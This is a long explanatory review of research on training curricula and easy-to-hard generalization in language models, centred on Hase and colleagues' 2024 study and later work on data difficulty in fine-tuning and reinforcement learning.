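# Do pretrained language models still need carefully designed training curricula?

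## The claim, and what a training curriculum is

A training curriculum is a plan for which examples a machine learning model sees, and when, based on their difficulty. Most curricula start with easy examples and add harder ones later. The usual alternative is random order, where the developer samples uniformly from examples of all difficulties throughout training. Researchers have argued since the early 1990s about whether curricula are worth the effort. Large language models have reopened the argument because they have already learned a great deal before anyone picks examples for a specific task.

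Most of that learning happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further for particular uses. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it example answers and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make similar answers more likely. In-context learning puts the examples in the prompt, before the question, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness, such as comparing a final number with the known solution, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm for it is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to a problem and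 scores each by how its reward compares with the group's average.

### A remark in a related-work section

The claim that pretrained models might not need curricula comes from research on a different problem, scalable oversight, which is how to give a model good training signals on tasks whose answers people cannot easily judge. Even people with or working towards a PhD can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics questions wrong, so training answers for such questions are expensive and unreliable. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. These models often did nearly as well as models trained on hard questions.

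In their review of earlier work, they distinguish their study from research on curriculum learning. That research looks for the best order of the training data, whereas they varied only how hard the data was. They then write that models generalize surprisingly well from easy to hard data, "potentially alleviating the need for heavily engineered ...". This claim is one hedged sentence, and no experiment in the paper compares one order of examples with another. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* that this study and a similar one showed that easy reasoning problems can help with harder ones but did not investigate the role of a curriculum.

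Hase and colleagues give an argument for the remark later, with their results. They note that their findings contrast with older work on curricula, and think the likely reason is that a model like Llama-2-70b, the 70-billion-parameter model in their main experiments, learned much more in pretraining than the models in that older work ever did. A little easy data is then enough for elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has. This is plausible, but it applies only to what pretraining has already supplied. It gives no reason to drop the curriculum when training has to teach a new skill.

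### Starting small

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small network from scratch to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. The network was recurrent, meaning it fed its own internal state back in at every step, which gave it a kind of memory. The task required memory because in a sentence like "boys who chase dogs see girls", the verb "see" has to agree with "boys", several words back. When Elman trained the network on the full language from the outset, it failed even on the training sentences.

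He then split the training into five phases. The first used 10,000 simple sentences, and the share of complex sentences rose by 25 percentage points with each phase until the last had only complex ones. The network went through each set five times. This time it learned the grammar and could also handle new sentences. In a second experiment, Elman kept the original sentences but limited the network's memory, cutting off the feedback after every third or fourth word and lengthening the window with each phase. This also worked. He did not claim that starting small always helps, and pointed out that on some problems a network given only part of the data settles on a wrong generalization, so it has to "start big".

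Four years later Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to replicate the result and got the opposite one. Their grammars resembled Elman's, but most added constraints of meaning (anyone can walk, but only a human can walk something else, and that something has to be a dog). Across 240 runs they compared networks trained on the complex mix from the beginning with networks that worked up to it. Starting simple never did better in the main comparison, and in most conditions it did worse. Rohde and Plaut used a much lower learning rate and much larger starting weights than Elman had, but these changes don't easily explain the difference, because Elman reported that his network failed under various settings of both. Their explanation was that recurrent networks learn simple regularities before complex ones anyway, so the training data doesn't need to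 be ordered that way.

### A definition, and two parts to build

The name "curriculum learning" and a formal definition came from Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*. Let P(z) be the distribution of examples z that the model should finally learn from. A number λ rises from 0 to 1 over the course of training, and at each stage every example has a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1. The model trains on the reweighted distribution

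Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z).

This sequence of distributions is a curriculum if the weight of an example never falls and the entropy of Q_λ, a measure of how spread out it is, keeps rising. Training therefore starts on a narrow set of examples that only grows, until at λ = 1 every weight is 1 and the model is training on the full data. Elman's five phases would not qualify, because the simple sentences had disappeared by the end. The designer still has to decide what makes an example easy.

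In one experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a network learned to sort images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy set had only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Results were best when the network spent half of its maximum of 256 passes on the easy set before switching to the harder one. This network had seen more images in total than one trained without a curriculum, so the researchers also trained a network on both sets mixed together. The mixed-set network still did significantly worse than the one with the curriculum. In a second experiment, closer to modern language models, a network learned to rank candidates for the next word in 631 million five-word snippets of Wikipedia. It trained first on snippets made up of only the 5,000 most common words, and the vocabulary then grew by 5,000 words with each pass, up to 20,000. The average logarithm of the correct word's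 rank (lower is better) ended at 2.78, against 2.83 without the curriculum, a small but statistically significant difference.

Bengio and colleagues suggested that training on easy examples first helps because the network wastes less time on examples it is not yet ready for, and because the easy phase moves its weights into a region from which further training reaches a better solution. They compared the second effect to unsupervised pretraining, which then meant training a network on unlabelled data before its real task. If a curriculum is useful mainly because it provides a good starting point, a model that already has one from pretraining should gain less from a curriculum. Hase and colleagues offered similar reasoning fifteen years later, though pretraining in 2009 was done on a far smaller scale.

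A curriculum designer has to build two things, which *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) calls the difficulty measurer and the training scheduler. The measurer sorts the examples by difficulty, and the scheduler decides which subset the model gets at each point in training. A designer can easily get either one wrong. Sentence length is an easy measure to compute, but it may have little to do with how hard an example is for the model. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (2026) observes that "easy-to-hard" leaves the exact progression underspecified. Two teams can both follow it even if one keeps the easy examples when harder ones are added and the other drops them.

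### A robot hand that trained for thousands of simulated years

Hase and colleagues give no example of a heavily engineered curriculum, but a good candidate is the one in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI trained the hand's control program by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation and without a pretrained model. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the program only had to learn how to turn them. No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so the researchers varied friction, gravity, the size of the cube and much else, in the hope that a program that could handle all the variations would also work in the real world.

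The curriculum set how wide those variations were. Each physical quantity had a lower and an upper limit, which were equal at first, so training began in a single simulated world. The algorithm then repeatedly fixed one quantity at one of its limits, drew the others from their current ranges, and recorded how many goals the hand achieved. Once it had enough trials for that limit, it averaged the results. If the average was below a low threshold, the algorithm narrowed that quantity's range. If it was above a high threshold, the algorithm widened the range, so the hand faced harder conditions only after it had coped with the current ones.

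Training for the cube ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and added up to roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. The algorithm spared the team from tuning the ranges by hand, as they had in an earlier project, but they still had to choose the quantities, set the thresholds and build the system that kept measuring performance.

Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the ranges needed to grow gradually. They used a simpler task, turning a block to a given orientation, in simulation only. One program trained with growing ranges, while others trained from scratch with the ranges fixed at one of four widths. The program with growing ranges reached high performance much sooner, and the wider the fixed ranges, the longer training took. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that on a hard enough task a program starting from scratch would never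 learn, because it would succeed too rarely to get a useful reward.

### Twenty-five thousand image classifiers

By 2020, published studies had reported successes with both easy-first and hard-first training, along with a fair number of failures. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) tried to explain these mixed results by training over 25,000 models on four collections of labelled photographs. They scored each image by how consistently reference models classified it correctly when they had not been trained on it. They then tested 180 schedules for enlarging the training set, which varied in starting size, speed and shape of growth. They ran each schedule with easy images first, hard images first and images in random order. The random order served as a control because the training set grew in the same way, but difficulty did not affect when each image was added.

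With 540 combinations, some will beat ordinary training by luck, so Wu and colleagues also did 540 ordinary runs, split them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group as the baseline. Many curricula beat the average ordinary run, but none was significantly better than the best group. Order made no visible difference either, and on one benchmark a random ordering had the highest average accuracy.

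They also trained networks without a curriculum and recorded the point after which each network always classified a given image correctly. Similar networks learned the images in much the same order. This gives some support to Rohde and Plaut's idea that networks go from simple to complex on their own, at least within one family of architectures.

Easy-first order helped when training was very short and when labels were wrong. At 17,600 steps a curriculum gained nothing, but at 1,760 it beat ordinary training, and at 352 its advantage was larger still. At 352 steps, even a training set that grew in random order beat ordinary training. When Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels in one image collection, easy-first training won by a wide margin at every level. But at 20% and 60%, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images, so they acted more as filters than as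 curricula.

Wu and colleagues chose these two situations to imitate the training of large text models, where the data is messy and too plentiful for many passes. The study therefore does not rule out a benefit from ordering data for language models, but it provides little evidence for one. Every model in it classified images, and they warn against applying the results to dissimilar tasks. Their difficulty scores were also fixed before training began, so the study did not test anything like the robot hand's method.

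### Three questions

Some of the disagreement about curricula comes from running three questions together. Which difficulties must the training data contain? Does it matter in what order they come? And does difficulty have to follow the model's progress, or will a timetable do? Imagine a developer with 300 arithmetic problems, a hundred each with two, five and eight steps, who wants a model that can solve the eight-step kind. She could run any of these comparisons:

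- Train one model on the two-step problems alone and another on the eight-step problems alone.
- Train two models on all 300 problems, sorted by number of steps for one and shuffled for the other.
- Train two models on all 300 in sorted order, moving one up after a fixed number of passes and the other once it solves 80% of its current level.

Even if the two-step problems teach as well as the eight-step ones, sorting all 300 problems might work better than shuffling them, and a model that advances on a fixed schedule might stall because it reaches harder problems too early. Leaving out the eight-step problems could ruin the result even if sorting makes no difference.

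Hase and colleagues tested what the data must contain. Their results are at most suggestive about order and pace, the focus of most of the design work in a heavily engineered curriculum. Elman, Rohde and Plaut, and Wu and colleagues mainly tested order, although the scrambled-label result shows how easily an effect of content can be mistaken for an effect of order.

The value of following the model's progress is harder to isolate. Bengio and colleagues proposed choosing examples "neither too easy nor too hard" for the learner at that moment, but in their own experiments they fixed the pace arbitrarily. The robot hand's training did follow its progress, but it was compared with training on ranges that never changed. No run widened the ranges on a timetable, so the speed-up could have come from gradual growth alone. Another problem arises when the model being trained also supplies the difficulty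 scores, because the scores then change as it learns. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* points out that an apparently steady progression from easy to hard may then come from the schedule or merely from the shifting scores.

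## Fine-tuning on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Hase and colleagues tested whether a model needs hard training data to answer hard questions. They sorted the questions in each of four public datasets by difficulty, gave a pretrained model either only easy or only hard examples, and tested it on other hard questions. The easy examples stood for questions people can label reliably and the hard ones for questions they can't, although the researchers had the correct answers to both, so they could score the test.

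Most of the experiments used the base version of Meta's Llama-2-70b, which was not trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Others used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, a chat version, Alibaba's Qwen-72b and Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7b. All of these models date from 2023 and are far weaker than those of 2026, so the results need checking against later work.

### Seven ways to call a question hard

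Two of the question sets, ARC and MMLU, contain multiple-choice exam questions. ARC has 4,521 science questions for American pupils in grades 3 to 8. MMLU is a broad exam benchmark, from which the study uses 1,143 high-school and 603 college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science. StrategyQA contains yes/no trivia questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GSM8k contains school arithmetic word problems, and the model has to produce the number itself.

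Six of the seven measures of hardness describe a question as a person would see it: its school level, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, the kind of thinking it requires (from remembering a fact up to evaluating an argument), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. Hase and colleagues calculated the seventh by averaging the probability that several models of around 7 billion parameters gave to the correct answer, in most cases after training on increasing amounts of data. A lower average meant a harder question. No question set had all seven measures.

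Accuracy fell as questions got harder on nearly every measure of hardness, so each measure seems to capture something real. But the measures agreed only weakly. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Hase explained why grade level and expert difficulty ratings don't match in ARC. Exam writers need both easy and hard questions within each grade to rank pupils, so the ratings are independent of grade by design. Sorting ARC by grade for a curriculum would therefore give quite a different order from sorting it by rating. Hase had hoped to find out which kind of hardness matters most for generalization, but the data was too patchy, because the subject and the question set often changed along with the measure.

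### Ten examples in a prompt, or 160 in training

The researchers used the examples in three ways. For in-context learning, they put ten examples in the prompt for ARC and MMLU and eight for StrategyQA and GSM8k, since longer prompts helped little. For the linear probe, they left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier to pick the right answer from its internal activations. For QLoRA, they kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. The probe and QLoRA each used 160 examples. The StrategyQA and GSM8k examples usually included step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought.

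The researchers limited each training set to 160 examples because a fair comparison needs equal amounts of easy and hard data, and they had to save most of the 603 college questions for the test. They ran each experiment five times with different random draws of examples.

A curriculum can make very little difference with these methods. In-context learning doesn't change the weights, and a linear probe trained to convergence reaches nearly the same solution regardless of the order of its examples. QLoRA does change the model, but it made only about 12 updates, using 160 examples in batches of 50. Hase and colleagues did not compare orders, and a fair test of a curriculum would have needed longer training.

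### The supervision gap recovered

Their main measure is the supervision gap recovered:

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on the same hard test questions. "Easy" and "Hard" are the model's scores after it sees easy or hard examples, and "Unsupervised" is its score with no examples. Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without examples, 57% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones. Easy examples raise its accuracy by 7 points and hard examples by 10, so easy examples recover 70% of the gap.

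The ratio becomes unstable when training on hard data adds little. If the baseline scores 50%, training on easy data gives 50.5% and training on hard data gives 51%, then easy data recovers half of the gap. If the easy-data score were one point higher, at 51.5%, the recovery would jump to 150%. StrategyQA provided 427 hard test questions, so one percentage point is about four questions.

Easy data looks better when the baseline is low. Suppose a model scores 24% with easy examples and 28% with hard ones. The easy examples recover 83% of the gap between the baseline and the hard-data score if the baseline is 4% (20/24), but only 67% if it is 16% (8/12), even though they fall four points short of the hard ones in both cases. The baseline on GSM8k is very low. Llama-2-70b got 4.8% of problems right across all difficulties with no examples, and 56.2% with eight.

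Some of that jump may only reflect how the model formats its answers. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that common scoring programs for GSM8k take the last number in the output as the answer, even when the model has boxed its answer elsewhere. Correct answers then count as wrong, and examples in the prompt appear to improve the model's reasoning when they mainly fix its formatting. Hase and colleagues used their own prompts, so this error may not have affected their results. After Cheng and colleagues corrected for it, examples still helped Llama-2-7b considerably, so at least part of the gain for the larger Llama-2 is probably real.

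Even a full recovery doesn't mean that the model is good at the task. On the MMLU questions of both levels, Llama-2-70b got 48% right with no examples and 57% with ten random ones. Hase and colleagues treat the score with hard data as an upper bound, but the bound applies only to what ten or 160 hard examples can do, and a curriculum would aim to exceed it.

### What easy data recovered

With in-context learning, Llama-2-70b recovered between about 70% and 100% of the gap on every measure in the main comparison:

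| Question set | Easy examples | Hard examples and test | Gap recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, by grade | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 96% (± 10 points) |
| ARC, by expert rating | 1 | 3 | 98% (± 36) |
| ARC, by kind of thinking | levels 1–2 | levels 4–5 | 100% (± 20) |
| MMLU, by school level | high school | college | 97% (± 59) |
| StrategyQA, by reasoning steps | 1–2 | 4–5 | 72% (± 93) |
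| GSM8k, by reasoning steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 79% (± 60) |

The estimates are high, but most of the intervals are very wide. For StrategyQA, the data is compatible with easy examples having no effect and also with their working much better than hard ones. Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant, but they tested only whether the recovery differs from zero, and for both MMLU and StrategyQA the p-value is about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. When they tested on questions of every difficulty, which gave them far more data, the estimates for MMLU, StrategyQA and GSM8k rose to 100%, 87% and 98%, with intervals of 27 to 39 points either way. Only ARC has a reasonably precise estimate for hard questions, and it is also the set on which the model needed the least help, since it got 86% right overall without any examples.

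QLoRA gave similar results on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but easy data recovered less of the gap on GSM8k. Hase and colleagues point out that easy and hard data were about equally good on GSM8k as a whole, because models given easy examples did better on the easy and medium problems. That result is useful for choosing data for a mixed workload, but it doesn't help a developer who wants a model for the long problems. In the AXRP interview, Hase said that the gap "grows a bit" when the examples contain short chains of reasoning and the test problems require long ones.

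Earlier studies had also found that hard examples can work better than easy ones. Hase and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which BERT, a much smaller language model, did worse on commonsense questions after fine-tuning on easy data, and work from 2023 in which GPT-3 did better on StrategyQA and GSM8k with complex examples in the prompt than with simple ones. Hard examples also did better in their own tests on those two datasets. They added an estimate of how much performance is lost by using easy examples instead, and on most of their tasks the loss was surprisingly small.

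Model size made no clear difference. On the MMLU questions, the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 all recovered close to 100%. Hase wrote in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (2024), a post for the Allen Institute for AI, that this suggests easy data will remain about as good as hard data as models become more capable. Three sizes from one family are weak evidence for this forecast, particularly since the smallest and the largest came out in the same year and were trained on the same kind of text.

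The gap in difficulty between training and test questions did matter. When the test used college questions, prompt examples from ARC recovered 74% at 8th-grade level and 57% at 3rd-grade level. High-school examples had recovered 97%, but they came from MMLU, like the test itself, so the drop from 97% to 74% may partly come from the change of question set. The drop from 74% to 57% happened within ARC and is better evidence that difficulty matters. Even so, 3rd-grade examples gave more than half the benefit of college ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) used a finer scale of difficulty and reported a much less favourable result, with generalization falling markedly as the gap widened.

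### When easy data is cheaper or cleaner

If training on an easy example improves a model nearly as much as training on a hard one, a developer on a budget may do better with easy data, because she can afford more of it. Hase and colleagues tested this with linear probes on sets of 10 to 320 examples, assuming that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, so that 80 easy questions cost the same as 40 hard ones. More often than not, the easy set gave higher accuracy on hard questions. This advantage depends on the extra examples being useful, and doubling the number gains very little once a probe has learned nearly all it can from 40 questions of that kind.

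Hase and colleagues ran a second comparison with equal budgets, in which they mislabeled some of the MMLU training questions, at twice the rate for hard questions as for easy ones. Training on easy data gave better results once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Error rates like these do occur. The researchers cite estimates that experts are about 90% accurate on MMLU and at most 72% accurate on GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions.

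The assumption about cost has less evidence behind it. Hase and colleagues note that MMLU has almost twice as many high-school questions as college ones in their five subjects, but the cost of writing and checking a question could differ by much more or much less than that. They also varied cost and noise in separate experiments. A hard dataset that is both more expensive and less accurate would be at a larger disadvantage than either experiment shows.

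These comparisons bear on whether a curriculum should include a hard stage. Where specialists have to write every answer, as in medicine or law, the money for that stage might be better spent on more easy examples. The argument is weaker in mathematics or programming, because developers can often check answers automatically, and a hard problem with a known solution then gives as clean a training signal as an easy one.

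### Elicitation

Hase and colleagues explain these results by elicitation, which they think hardly depends on how difficult the examples are. Ten questions about high-school biology can't teach a model college biology, but they might show it that the task is to answer biology questions correctly. A base model won't necessarily do this without such examples, because its training text contains plenty of wrong answers. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples may activate an internal representation of truth, which would be the same for easy and hard questions.

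Learning the format, for instance that the output should be one of four options, seems to explain only part of the effect. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts in the right format with trivial content, such as which of cheese, apple, carrot and bread is usually yellow. These prompts didn't work as well as real exam questions, and in three of four comparisons the best kind of example was significantly better than the others. In the AXRP interview, Hase estimated that the trivial prompts accounted for "somewhere around half" of the effect, though he called the data noisy. He attributed the rest to the model learning from the examples which subject it is dealing with.

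Hase and colleagues reject the format account because accuracy varied with the hardness of the examples, but they also claim that elicitation barely depends on hardness. These claims are in some tension, though they could both be true if hardness matters little among real exam questions and more once the questions become trivial. However, Llama-2-70b gained nothing from hard examples on StrategyQA without written-out reasoning. This result fits badly with the elicitation explanation, because a general signal to answer truthfully should have helped there too.

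Later work supports the broader idea that small amounts of fine-tuning draw on what a model already has. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method in which the model labels its own training examples. An algorithm searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, and the developer then fine-tunes the model on them. On GSM8k and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, this worked as well as fine-tuning on the correct labels. The researchers found this so suspicious that they re-ran the experiment several times to make sure they had not accidentally used the real answers. The model's own labels can't contain facts it lacks, so if the correct labels work no better, they are probably not teaching it new facts either.

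In the interview, Hase contrasted this with getting a model to do something "truly novel", where there is no reason to think it learned the skill in pretraining. He compared that case to older research on compositional generalization, in which networks often fail to combine familiar parts in ways their training data never showed. Elman's network likewise had no pretrained skill to elicit, because it had to learn its grammar from scratch.

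### Memorised answers and labelled questions

Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had seen the test questions in pretraining, and they note that Qwen-72b appears to have trained on StrategyQA questions with the reasoning written out. If a model has memorised the answers to hard questions, easy examples may prompt it to recall them as well as hard examples do, so contamination could produce the pattern the study found. Recalling memorised answers would also be a kind of elicitation, but the result would not carry over to new hard questions. The researchers recommend repeating the tests on private questions or questions written after the model's pretraining ended.

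Every hard question in the study also needed a reliable answer so that the researchers could mark it, but the questions that motivated the work don't have one. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to tasks such as unsolved scientific problems. This limitation matters for their suggestion that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard benchmarks are too easy for these methods for another reason. Truth is often the most prominent difference between the answer options on a benchmark, but in real data other differences may be more prominent to the model. They trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, with very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then used it to judge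 harder material. When they added a line to GSM8k problems saying that a character agreed with one of two proposed solutions, chosen at random, most of the methods they tested lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, the probe's judgments followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

The easy-data probe succeeded on only one task, which was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones when nearly all of the task's training data was safe. The probe used none of that data. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, while no rival method exceeded 75%. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the figure was only 67%. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, and comparing two numbers is very different from answering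 a high-school science exam, so their results don't directly contradict the earlier ones. They do show that a signal from easy data can track the wrong feature, and that a developer without labels for the hard task wouldn't notice.

### More than 160 examples

In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether easy data still works well when there is much more of it. They used newer models, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, and measured difficulty by the length of the reference solution, after checking that a stronger model solved problems with longer solutions less often. In a first experiment, they divided three large datasets into thirds by difficulty and fine-tuned the smaller model separately on each third. Training on the hardest third never gave the best score. The scores for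 easy, medium and hard data were 61.1%, 68.3% and 61.7% on one mathematics dataset, and 71.7%, 70.1% and 69.0% on another. On a science dataset, hard data did much worse than easy data, at 41.2% against 53.4%.

They then varied the amount of data and its difficulty together. For any fixed amount, accuracy rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell. The best difficulty increased as the amount of data grew, and the gains from easy data levelled off sooner. Consistent with this, removing the hardest tenth of a training set helped when the set was small, and removing the easiest tenth helped when it was large. If this pattern extends down to 160 examples, Hase and colleagues tested easy data at a training-set size that favoured it.

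These tests mixed problems of different difficulties, so they don't isolate performance on hard ones. To isolate it, Liu and colleagues used artificial arithmetic problems with an exact number of operations. They first trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems with two to eight operations, then fine-tuned copies of it, each on a single level of difficulty, and tested them on problems with two to twenty operations. Fine-tuning on relatively easy problems made the model better at easy problems but worse at hard ones, so the numerator of the supervision gap recovered would be negative. Fine-tuning on very hard problems made the model worse at every level when there was too little data, but with more data it began to improve results on the hard part of the test.

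Liu and colleagues explain this as the sum of two gaps. The generalization gap is the performance a model loses because it has seen only a limited sample of the kind of problem it trains on. The extrapolation gap is what it loses because the test problems are of a different kind. Easy data makes the generalization gap small and the extrapolation gap large, and hard data does the reverse. More data shrinks the generalization gap most where it was largest, so the best training difficulty rises as the dataset grows. They also found that the best difficulty depends on the model, since a stronger one can benefit from harder data. This supports choosing difficulty to suit the model and the amount of data, but it doesn't show whether difficulty should change during training.

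Results from fine-tuning on a few hundred examples fit this account less well. *LIMO* (2025), a study of fine-tuning on small, carefully chosen sets, compared models trained on 500 easy competition problems, 500 harder ones and 500 from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest. The model trained on the AIME problems did best, scoring 91.2% on a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. *LIMO* also explains the benefit of fine-tuning as elicitation, but the difficulty of the examples clearly mattered here. One possible reason is that harder problems have longer solutions, so the AIME examples may have shown the model how to reason at length. If so, their difficulty was incidental. Liu and colleagues' finding about stronger models is another possible explanation.

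### Newer models

None of these studies repeats the original design on a recent model, and for mathematics the in-context version may no longer be worth repeating. Cheng and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt did not improve the reasoning of strong recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions nearly always did slightly worse with examples than without. Even replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference. With such a model, "Hard" and "Unsupervised" are almost equal, so the gap to recover, which is the denominator of the ratio, is close to zero. These models had already been trained on instructions, which probably elicited much of the ability that still had to be elicited in Llama-2.

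The closest recent equivalent, *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train small models on either all five difficulty levels of MATH or only levels 1 to 3. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on the hard problems when trained without them, scoring 29.0% against 24.9% at level 4 and 14.9% against 12.5% at level 5. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the difference at level 4 was smaller (38.1% against 36.7%), and training on all five levels gave a better result at level 1. Training on only the easier levels took about 45% as many steps. This goes further than the original finding because easy data beat a mix that included hard data, even without accounting for cost or wrong labels.

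*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that training on a broad mixture of problems generally gave better results than training only on the very easy problems of GSM8k or only on extremely hard ones from another dataset. It studied on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. The mixture also came from a different source, so data quality may explain some of the difference.

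*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) used the same algorithm as *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* but reached almost the opposite conclusion. It tested which problems are best for GRPO when only a limited number can be labeled, and the hardest ones consistently gave the largest gains. Training only on problems that the base model solved less than a quarter of the time gave results up to 23.5% better, in relative terms, than training on the rest. Easy problems added very little. However, the two studies define "hard" differently. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* used the levels in MATH, which are fixed ratings of how hard a problem is for human students. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* ranked problems by how often the model itself failed, so a problem that counts as hard for a weak model could count as easy for a stronger one.

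## Ten difficulty levels measured by what models get wrong

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* bases difficulty on models' answers rather than human opinion, because a question that is hard for a student can be easy for a model, or the other way round. Yeganeh Kordi and four colleagues, most of them at Brown University, used the answers of thousands of models to rank the questions in six datasets, then cut each ranking into ten levels. They fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. They concluded that training only on easy or only on hard data doesn't give consistent gains across the whole range, and that "taking shortcuts with respect to difficulty is risky".

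### Difficulty and ability on one scale

The ranking comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, applied here with language models in place of students. A student's test score depends on how hard the questions were, and a question's failure rate depends on which students tried it. Item response theory therefore estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the full grid of right and wrong answers.

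The researchers used the simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960. If θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty, then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. When ability is 2 points above difficulty, exp(−2) is about 0.14, so the chance is 1/1.14, or 88%. It is 50% when the two are equal and 12% when ability is 2 points below difficulty. Nobody observes θ or β directly, so a fitting procedure looks for the values that best explain the grid.

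The formula affects the study less than one might expect, because the ten levels depend only on the order of the questions by difficulty. In a Rasch model, if every model has answered every question, the number of models that got a question right holds all the information about its difficulty, so sorting by fitted difficulty gives the same order as sorting by failure rate. More elaborate versions of the formula can change that order. The researchers tried some that allow for lucky guesses, for questions that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, and for questions that even the best model sometimes misses, but rejected them because the results made little sense. The most elaborate version put questions that no model had solved near the middle of the scale.

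The ranking seems reliable. When the researchers refitted it with a random quarter of the models, the order barely changed (rank correlation of at least 0.998). Two models from Alibaba's newer Qwen3 family, whose answers were not used in the ranking, also did worse as the difficulty level rose.

### Building the levels

The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that recorded how each model did on each question of several benchmarks. Each dataset had answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models.

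| Dataset | Content | Questions | Questions per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions in many subjects | 12,032 | about 1,203 |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 525 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 1,324 | about 132 |
| GSM8k | school arithmetic word problems | 1,319 | about 132 |
| ARC | school science | 1,170 | 117 |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories, such as murder mysteries | 756 | about 76 |

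The leaderboard scores models on test questions, so those questions also had to serve as training data. For MATH, the leaderboard uses only problems rated level 5, the benchmark's highest difficulty level, so even the "easy" tenth consists of problems that the benchmark's makers considered hard.

The researchers fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models from 2024, four from the Qwen2.5 family and three from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For every level of every dataset, they took a fresh copy of the model and trained all its weights on that level for five passes through the data (epochs). They then tested the copy on the other nine levels and subtracted the original model's score on each. The results for each model and dataset form a ten-by-ten grid, with training levels as rows and test levels as columns. A positive number means the training helped. The diagonal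 is empty because the training and test questions there would be the same.

Fine-tuning on MATH's final answers or its written solutions made every model significantly worse, so the researchers sampled dozens of solutions per problem from Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and replaced the original solution wherever a sampled one was correct. Problems that neither model solved presumably kept their original solutions, and the harder levels would contain more of these problems. If so, a model trained on hard MATH problems also saw more of the original solutions that had made models worse.

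### Gains close to the training level

The main results are for the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B. Its gains were biggest when the training and test questions were about equally hard. The gains shrank as the difficulty gap grew, and when the gap was large enough, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions.

The pattern differed between datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest level did well on nearby easy levels, but its performance dropped quickly and was poor in the upper half of the scale. On BBH, training on the hardest levels made the model worse at easy questions. On ARC, training on any one level had almost no effect on performance at the others. On GSM8k, the Qwen models improved moderately across levels, while the Llama models showed no benefit at most levels. The researchers don't discuss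 MATH and MuSR separately.

They describe the results as broadly consistent across the seven models and expect them to hold for larger ones, though the largest model tested has 14 billion parameters. ARC is also an odd example of poor generalization between levels, since a model that doesn't improve with training has no gains to carry over to other levels.

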